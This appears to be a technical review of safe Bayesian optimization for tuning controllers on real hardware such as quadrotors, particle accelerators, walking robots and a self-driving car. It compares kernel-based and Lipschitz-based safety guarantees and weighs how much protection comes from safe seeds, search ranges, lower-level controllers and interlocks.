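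Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the lengthscale of 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to produce very different performance. The noise setting mostly accounted for errors in the drone's starting position, since the cameras were accurate. The noise was twice as large as κ, so a single flight reduced the GP's standard deviation at the tested setting only from 5% to 4.5%.

For the nonlinear controller, they expected an improvement of about 20%, so they set κ to 20% of the first controller's tracking error and the noise to 5%. The lengthscale was again 0.05. They later judged these values conservative for the real drone.

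They fixed all these numbers before the first flight and never updated them. In ordinary regression, one would fit the kernel settings to the data. But in a search, earlier results determine where the next data are collected, and a few similar results near the seed can make the function look smoother than it is. The fitted lengthscale would then be too long, and the GP would classify distant settings as safe from very little evidence. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that bounds fitted in this way are not guaranteed to contain the true function.

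Kirschner and colleagues put much of their knowledge of the accelerators into the ranges they chose for the settings. They rescaled the ranges and used a lengthscale of 0.2, which is appropriate if moving a setting by less than 10% of its range changes the losses only moderately. They worked with machine experts to choose ranges for which this was true. If a range is twice as wide as it should be, the effect is the same as doubling the lengthscale.

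They also describe how operators can check the model. After the first safe trial, the program plots the values of each setting that it predicts to be safe. If an expert considers the interval too wide, they can shorten the lengthscale or narrow the range before the machine continues. During the search, similar plots show whether the measurements stay inside the predicted bands. In their artificial example, a lengthscale of 0.5 gives an incorrect safe set after the first measurement, and the search then tries an unsafe setting. Lengthscales of 0.1 and 0.2 do not cause this error.

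Such a plot lets an operator interpret an abstract number by answering a practical question, such as whether a magnet setting can change by 0.2 A. It is less helpful for judging interactions between parameters, because each plot shows a single line through a space with up to 16 dimensions. Kirschner and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way the model does not account for.

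### The case against heuristic widths

Fiedler and colleagues object that none of this fits the problem SafeOpt was designed for. If a single unsafe trial is unacceptable, nobody can find a good width by trial and error on the machine, because the tuning itself could cause an unsafe trial.

They first tested how often the bounds fail at width 2. They generated 100 functions with norm 10. For each function, they fitted a GP with the correct kernel to 100 noisy measurements, and repeated this 10,000 times. On average, the function left the GP's bounds somewhere in 27% of the repetitions. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the bounds must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others.

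Many of these failures would never lead to an unsafe trial, because they occur far from the data, where SafeOpt would seldom classify a setting as safe. The measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the GP predicts zero with a wide band, and a function with norm 10 can easily leave that band.

The 2,862 unsafe runs in 10,000 mentioned at the start of this report came from the worst of the 100 functions. On average across all 100, about 4% of runs were unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with the computed width, in searches of 20 trials each, giving it bounds on the norm that were too low, correct or too high. Performance is how far a search got from the safety limit towards the best possible value, as a share of the distance between them.

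| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, width 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

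Using the correct norm eliminated the violations, but the search never started in almost a third of the runs. Doubling the bound as a precaution stopped two-thirds of the runs.

Mathematicians have several exact descriptions of the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns engineering knowledge into an upper bound. One treats the norm as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid variation, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number for a particular drone. Others use function values at finitely many settings, which give only lower bounds because the function may spike sharply between those settings.

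A wrong lengthscale can make matters worse. With the common squared-exponential kernel, a function that varies faster than the chosen lengthscale allows may have no finite norm, so no width would be large enough. Fiedler and colleagues also saw violations with a Matérn kernel whose lengthscale was four times too long, though their figures for this test conflict. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function, but the average cannot be higher than the worst case.

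All these tests used artificial functions, and the results depend on the chosen norm of 10. They show that a width of 2 can fail badly when the rest of the model is right, but not how often it fails on real machines. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic has worked well in reported applications.

### Safety from a slope bound alone

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the safety decision away from the GP. The engineer supplies a bound L on the slope of the safety function and a bound E on the measurement error. After measuring y at a setting a, the program adds every setting a′ for which

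y − E − L|a − a′| ≥ limit

The GP is used only to choose which safe setting to try next. Suppose the limit is 0, E is 0.2 and L is 4. If the reading at a gain of 1.0 is 1.0, every gain up to 1.2 counts as safe. If the reading at 1.2 is then 0.8, the safe set extends to 1.35.

If the two bounds are correct, every trial is safe, so the guarantee involves no probability. The engineer can change the kernel, the lengthscale or the confidence width during the search without affecting safety. In the tests above, LoSBO chose its trials with a confidence width of 2, which was far too small to be a valid bound for those functions but made the search faster.

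Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering an E of twice the largest possible error. If E only equals the largest possible error, a safe setting just inside the limit may still produce a noisy reading below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Doubling E prevents these false alarms but slows the search.

Fiedler and colleagues could not carry over SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually explores everything it can safely reach, and they suspect that their search sometimes fails to. Their method also subtracts the full error bound from every reading, whereas a GP's uncertainty shrinks when the machine repeats a trial. For problems with more settings, they propose a variant that needs no grid. Each measurement certifies a ball of settings around it as safe, and an ordinary optimizer searches inside these balls.

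### The slope must be guessed too

One objection is that engineers don't know the Lipschitz constant L either. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped this slope bound from SafeOpt for that reason, and they consider a kernel more intuitive to specify. Bottero and colleagues call L a difficult tuning parameter. Fiedler and colleagues take the opposite view because a slope bound has a physical meaning, such as how much the overshoot can change when a gain changes by 0.1.

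The two kinds of assumption are closer than this dispute suggests, because a Matérn kernel like the drone's also implies a typical slope. The slope has a standard deviation of √3 κ/ℓ, which is 3.5 for κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, so a slope bound of 7 corresponds to two standard deviations. Steeper slopes are unlikely under the GP, while LoSBO assumes they never occur. If the real slope in the example above were 6 instead of 4, the true value at a gain of 1.2 could be as low as −0.4, and LoSBO would still have classified that gain as safe.

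Measurements can refute a slope bound L but never confirm it. If two gains 0.1 apart give readings of 0.9 and 0.1, and each reading is off by at most 0.1, the slope somewhere between them is at least 6. Readings that agree with the bound don't rule out steeper stretches elsewhere. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L from trials on the machine doesn't solve this, because those trials would already have to be safe. In their simulations, they computed L from the true function and added 10%, so LoSBO's lack of safety violations there follows from the theorem and does not test whether engineers can find L.

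In their later summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues say that practitioners must judge the slope bound case by case. This is easier for a smooth response than for a walking robot.

### A slope bound on a self-driving car

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari et al., 2025) reports the first hardware test of this approach. The researchers worked with engineers from the car supplier ZF to tune the controller that steers a self-driving car along a planned path. Each car model needs its own tuning because drive trains, wheels and dampers differ. Every trial was one lap of a test track.

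The original LoSBO has a single limit, on performance. Menn and colleagues extended it to several limits, each with its own slope bound and error bound. A new setting must qualify under all of them. If one limit allows a step of 0.3 from a tested setting and another allows 0.1, the program may move only 0.1, unless a different tested setting certifies points farther out under the second limit. Engineers therefore have to supply both bounds for each limit, and underestimating any one of them voids the guarantee.

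Menn and colleagues suggest estimating the slopes from simulation data or from a sensitivity analysis, which varies the settings and records how strongly the results respond. In simulation, their method performed about as well as the version of SafeOpt that handles several limits. On the real car, it improved the first controller, and the car did not leave the track or break any other limit. They contrast this with the violations in the earlier race-car test.

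The two cars aren't a controlled comparison, because the race car was deliberately driven near its handling limit. The new test does show that a slope bound taken from engineering knowledge can be loose enough for safety and still tight enough for the search to make progress. But a simulator that leaves out a source of instability would understate the slope where the car is most dangerous.

### Learning the assumptions from data

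In 2022, Rothfuss and colleagues learned the GP's starting assumptions from data on related tasks instead of guessing them. Their method looks for a model with the narrowest intervals that still contain the known results of those tasks as often as they should. Tests on a high-precision motion system showed that such a model can speed up the search while keeping it safe.

This approach suits a manufacturer that tunes many similar axes. But the new axis must resemble the earlier ones, and it may not if it has a damaged bearing or an unusual load. Someone also had to collect the earlier data safely, so the first machine of a new type still needs hand-set assumptions. Intervals that are right 95% of the time on average may still be wrong at the few settings where a mistake would have serious consequences.

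In 2024, Lübsen and colleagues, whose earlier work included research on the laser system at the European XFEL, combined trials on the real system with trials on a simplified model. The Gaussian process (GP) must estimate how closely the model resembles the real system. If it overestimates the resemblance, a setting that works in simulation will look safe on the machine even if it isn't. Their method finds a range of GP hyperparameters that fit the data and widens the safety bounds to cover that range.

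Such caution slows the search. In the first worked example in this report, a gain of 1.1 counted as safe with a lengthscale of 0.5 but not with 0.25, so a program that allows for both lengthscales must exclude that gain until it has more data. The simulated trials can supply some of that data, and in the published simulations they sped up the search considerably when the simplified model was good. The engineer must still specify which GP settings are plausible, and the true function must behave like a draw from one of the resulting models. The 2024 tests did not include hardware.

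PACSBO and its 2025 successor address the criticism most directly by estimating the norm from data. Both kept a real Furuta pendulum safe. The successor generates random functions that agree with the measurements so far, computes their norms and derives a bound that should also hold for the true function's norm. The estimate changes as data arrive, so the engineer no longer has to choose a bound at the start.

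Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the norm, so these algorithms get the upper bound from the way the program generates its random functions. If the real safety function has a sharp drop of a kind that the random functions almost never have, the estimated norm will be too low until a trial comes close to the drop. Fiedler and colleagues class an earlier norm estimate by Tokmak and colleagues as a heuristic for this kind of reason. The 2025 proof gives a guarantee, but only for functions that resemble the random ones. The same condition applies to the later scenario-based method, which does not use the norm. An engineer can inspect a sample of the random functions and judge whether the machine could behave more abruptly than any of them, which is easier than judging a norm.

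## What the starting point, the limits and the protection systems contributed

In most hardware experiments, engineers removed much of the danger before the Gaussian process (GP) made its first prediction. They supplied a working controller as the safe starting point, restricted the range of settings, kept other controllers running underneath and set limits short of real damage. Many machines could also stop a bad trial. So a search without violations isn't enough to show that the GP prevented any.

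### Protection on four machines

The table lists these protections for the Crazyflie quadrotor with event-triggered SafeOpt, the HIPA proton accelerator with safe LineBO, and the Franka arm and Go1 walking robot with GoSafeOpt.

| | Crazyflie | HIPA | Franka arm | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | Factory gains | Detuned settings at low current, normal settings at full current | 60% of the manufacturer's stiffness | Roughly hand-tuned gains |
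| Restriction on the search | 0 to 10 for each gain, including many unstable combinations | 2 A either way, the operators' usual range | 0 to 120% of the manufacturer's stiffness | Same gains on every leg, so 6 numbers instead of 24 |
| Control underneath | Attitude controller that holds the tilt | Feedback on beam current and position | Impedance controller | Predictive planner and whole-body controller |
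| Declared limit | Score somewhat below that of the factory gains | Warning level where one exists | Short distance from a wall | Largest tracking error |
| Response to a bad trial | Return to factory gains for the next flight | Interlock cuts the beam | Backup controller takes over | Backup controller takes over |
| Left to the algorithm | 4 position gains and when to start again | 5 or 16 magnet currents | 3 stiffness settings | 6 feedback gains for each gait |

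The algorithm adjusted only a small part of each machine, but that part could matter a great deal. Widmer and colleagues found, for example, that the Go1 needed the six feedback gains to walk properly because the planned torques alone did not produce the desired motion.

### Safe seeds

Holzapfel and colleagues note that manufacturers often supply a backup controller that is robust but not optimal. Such a controller makes a good starting point because it leaves room for improvement and similar controllers are usually safe too. Yang and colleagues obtained the starting gains for the walking robot Cassie from simulation.

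The seed also determines where the search can go. The Crazyflie's factory gain for horizontal position was 0.4, and the GP's lengthscale for that gain was 0.15, so the top of the range, 10, was 64 lengthscales away. The experimenters ran at most nine learning flights before changing the drone's task or controller, so the search could cover only a small area around the factory gains.

No published hardware experiment seems to have varied only the quality of the starting point. The tests at HIPA come closest. At low current, Kirschner and colleagues deliberately started from poor settings, and the unconstrained method CMA-ES passed a warning level without stopping the beam. At full current, they started from normal settings, already fairly close to the optimum, yet CMA-ES triggered an interlock within 50 steps. But the two tests also differed in current and number of magnets, so we can learn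 little from them about the effect of the starting point.

Two studies on the Franka arm started from different controller settings. GoSafeOpt started with a soft controller, while Baumann and colleagues started CoLSafe with the manufacturer's stiffness. Neither study reported a violation on the real arm, but they also used different algorithms and safety tests.

In the simulated fuel system of Schillinger and colleagues, increasing the number of safe initial measurements from 5 to 20 almost eliminated unsafe measurements, mainly because the extra data gave a better estimate of the kernel settings.

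A good seed also limits the loss when a search makes no progress. Zagorowska and colleagues simulated a drive with four known safe controllers, whose costs ranged from 20 to 241. Most searches reached a cost of about 5.7, but one stopped early and returned the best of the four original controllers, with a cost of 20. If the search had started with only the worst of the four and made no progress, it would have returned a controller with a cost of 241.

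### Search ranges

On the two quadrotors, the gain ranges offered little protection because the experimenters deliberately included unstable gains. At HIPA, each magnet could move only as far as operators normally move it. LineBO without constraints still triggered an interlock at step 19 while adjusting five magnets within these limits. A range that is safe for one magnet at a time may not be safe when five move together.

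Restricting the search to a narrower range can be enough to keep it safe. At the SuperKEKB collider, ordinary Bayesian optimization caused no beam aborts within small regions that operators had judged safe, but it tuned only three settings and could not leave its region during a run. A safe set allows larger moves when the data support them, so the engineer does not have to make the whole range safe beforehand.

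### Controllers underneath

The Crazyflie crashes suggest that the safety of a search depends partly on the controller below it. The drone crashed in some runs of plain SafeOpt with the weakened attitude controller, while Holzapfel and colleagues report no crashes in the hardware tests that changed only the flight path. The weaker controller was probably not the whole cause, because the drone did not crash with the event-triggered version, which used the same controller but discarded its old data.

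The simulated Go1 searches with and without force feedback from the feet point the same way, although they measured performance rather than falls.

Motion capture cameras help less directly, by giving a drone's position controller accurate measurements throughout the flight. The outdoor robots of Ostafew and colleagues had no such system and could lose track of their position when they strayed from the path. Repeating one of the quadrotor searches with less accurate position measurements would be useful, since a safe set learned with motion capture may not remain safe outdoors.

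### Limits and emergency stops

Setting the declared limit below the real danger clearly helped at HIPA, where Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES passed warning levels without stopping the beam. The particle-swarm search on the AR.Drone also broke its declared limits without a crash, as did the race car. In each case the experimenters had left enough margin for the machine to survive.

The margin between the starting controller's performance and the limit varied widely. On the first AR.Drone, a controller 10% worse than the seed would have broken the limit. The Crazyflie's limit allowed scores at least 23% worse than the factory gains achieved. A looser limit gives the search more freedom, but leaves less warning before a crash if the real danger is just beyond it.

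Researchers are unlikely to switch off an interlock to measure its value. An interlock limits the damage from a violation but does not make violations less frequent. At HIPA it also allowed Kirschner and colleagues to try unconstrained optimizers on the real machine, which they could hardly have done without it. They also write that operators often consider it unacceptable to breach the safety level, so a careful search is still needed even with an interlock.

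How well a person can supervise an experiment depends on how quickly danger develops. The race car had a safety driver, and accelerator operators can inspect plots of the predicted safe range before the search continues. A person is much less likely to save a quadrotor that becomes unstable within a second or two. Automatic backup controllers are more useful in that case, if they take over in time.

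### The same machine without the safety test

The starting point, the limits and the interlock protect both ordinary and safe optimizers, so comparisons that keep these three things the same can show what the safety test adds. In the table, the outdoor robot's safety test is a margin around its planned path, while the other tests use a safe set.

| Machine | Without the safety test | With it |
|---|---|---|
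| HIPA, low current, 5 magnets | Interlock at step 19 | No interlock |
| SwissFEL, 24 settings | Repeatedly below the minimum pulse energy | No violation |
| 900 kg outdoor robot | Limit exceeded in every drive | No violation in 10 drives |
| Go1 in simulation | 4.7% of trials unsafe in the trot, 8% in the crawl | No violation |

In the Go1 simulation, the ordinary optimizer started from the same safe gains as the others, but that was not enough to keep its later trials safe. The ordinary and safe optimizers also chose their trials differently, so the safety test may not account for the whole difference in safety.

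The HIPA comparison rests on only ten runs across two beam currents. Three of the four runs without constraints ended in an interlock, compared with one of the six with constraints. If the constraints made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would still occur about 12% of the time. This figure is rough because the runs also differed in method, magnets and current.

At HIPA, the constrained method without a step limit caused no interlock at low current, so the loss constraints were apparently sufficient. Kirschner and colleagues did not test a step limit without loss constraints, so it is unknown whether small steps alone would have prevented the interlock at step 19. At LANSCE, Leon and colleagues used a step limit without a loss limit, and in one run the losses rose well above their starting level.

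The evidence for a separate margin at HIPA is weaker. The full-current tests had no margin, but they also merged all the loss signals into one constraint, and either could have helped trigger the interlock. The outdoor robot gives better evidence because its planners differed only in how they applied the limits.

The effect of backup controllers is harder to judge. On the pendulum, Baumann and colleagues saw many failures with constrained optimization and none with GoSafe, but the two methods also chose their trials differently. No one has published a hardware run of GoSafe's risky stage with the backup switched off. The closest comparison is the fan test by Fisac and colleagues. Their quadrotor hit the ground only when they switched off the check on the GP's predictions, but they flew each version just once.

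Almost none of this work includes a simpler baseline, an optimizer that starts from the same seed and moves only a small, fixed distance from settings that have already proved safe, without using a GP to judge safety. If this baseline did as well as SafeOpt, most of the safety would come from cautious steps. LoSBO is close to this baseline, but its step sizes depend on the measured safety margin and an assumed slope.

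### Two readings of the evidence

A sceptic can argue that the theory contributed little, because engineers chose the starting point and the limits, often narrowed the range of settings, and usually set the confidence width by hand. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses no safe set, worked on the SuperKEKB accelerator and on a walking Go1 robot. A safety test is no use if every setting in the range is already safe.

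Defenders can reply that the method is meant to combine this knowledge with data. Berkenkamp and colleagues designed their quadrotor search to start from a controller that works poorly and improve it without a crash. On this view, experts supply ranges and safe settings as an ordinary part of using the method, just as engineers use their knowledge when they tune by hand.

The comparisons support the defenders' claim that the safety test is useful in practice. At HIPA, for example, the unconstrained optimizers triggered interlocks even with a seed and an operator's range. The comparisons provide much less evidence about the theorem, because the successful searches mostly used confidence widths that it does not justify. Comparing a constant width with the theorem's width on the same hardware would show what the proof adds in practice, but the theorem's width is larger and might prevent the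 search from moving at all.

### The effort of setting up a safe search

Control designers normally tune such parameters by hand on the real robot instead, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*. Widmer and colleagues call this slow and potentially damaging to the hardware, and say engineers often have to repeat it for new environments or movements. In one quadrotor study, experts had spent several days tuning the gains by hand.

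A safe search replaces some of that work with other decisions. For the linear axis, Zagorowska and colleagues had to specify:

- the two ends of the range for each of four gains;
- five lengthscales, including one for the step size;
- two kernel variances and a confidence width;
- limits on tracking error and vibration.

That makes 18 numbers for tuning four gains, not counting the noise level and the starting controller. The published search times of 18 to 253 minutes exclude the time spent choosing these numbers. An engineer can reuse many of them on a similar axis, but for a single machine the preparation may take longer than tuning by hand.

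The manufacturer's built-in tuner takes only two minutes, and König and colleagues call this kind of tuning the industry standard. Two of the three safe searches, GoOSE and grid-free SafeOpt, found more accurate gains than the tuner. But the tuner left the acceleration feedforward at zero, while the searches set it to 0.74 and 0.84, so some of their advantage may come from using an extra gain. A fairer comparison would let the tuner adjust this gain too, or have an engineer adjust it afterwards.

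To prepare for the Crazyflie experiments, Holzapfel and colleagues took the lengthscales from simulation and estimated the noise from measurements on the real drone. This is reasonable when a good simulator exists. Without one, the engineer has to run more experiments before the safe search can begin, and those experiments must also be safe.

Stenger and colleagues warn that automatic tuning sometimes only shifts the effort from tuning the controller to designing the score that the optimizer uses. With a poor score, the engineer may have to run the complete search several times. In a safe search, the engineer also has to express every important danger as a limit on a measured quantity, and the AR.Drone crashed when one of these limits was missing.

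Direct comparisons of total engineering hours are hard to find. Repeated tuning is the most promising case for saving time, because the preparation can be reused. Stenger and colleagues cite work on vehicle suspensions and path tracking in which Bayesian optimization reduced the time and expertise needed to adapt controllers to new vehicles. That benefit does not depend on a safe set, though a safe set may make it easier to run the search on a real car.

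### Industrial use up to 2026

Ordinary Bayesian optimization is already widely used. Stenger and colleagues report that Google's Vizier service, which uses it, has handled more than 70 million optimization problems. This total is not limited to physical machines, so it does not measure how many engineers tune hardware with Bayesian optimization.

Safe search is much less established. Of the 16 safe-exploration papers in the September 2026 review, six used laboratory demonstrators, five dealt with industrial and process control, and the other five covered walking robots, manipulation, a race car and robot hockey. Safe methods make up nearly half of the 11 industrial papers, compared with 15% of all 110 papers, so researchers evidently see a use for them on industrial equipment.

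These five papers do not show that factories use safe search routinely. Two are from the same line of research on precision axes, and the others cover the SwissFEL X-ray laser, an electric motor, and current and voltage control. The later steering test with the car supplier ZF is another sign of industrial interest, but it was also an experiment. Companies may use such methods without publishing the results, so published research cannot show how common they are.

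Stenger and colleagues conclude that research methods are more advanced than those used outside laboratory demonstrators. For safe search, they ask for a realistic application in which engineers determine the GP's settings and confidence width before optimization begins. They also suggest language-model agents could help guide a search by combining technical documents, code and expert advice. Such agents might reduce the preparation, but the reviewers say their safety and reliability still need thorough testing on real hardware.
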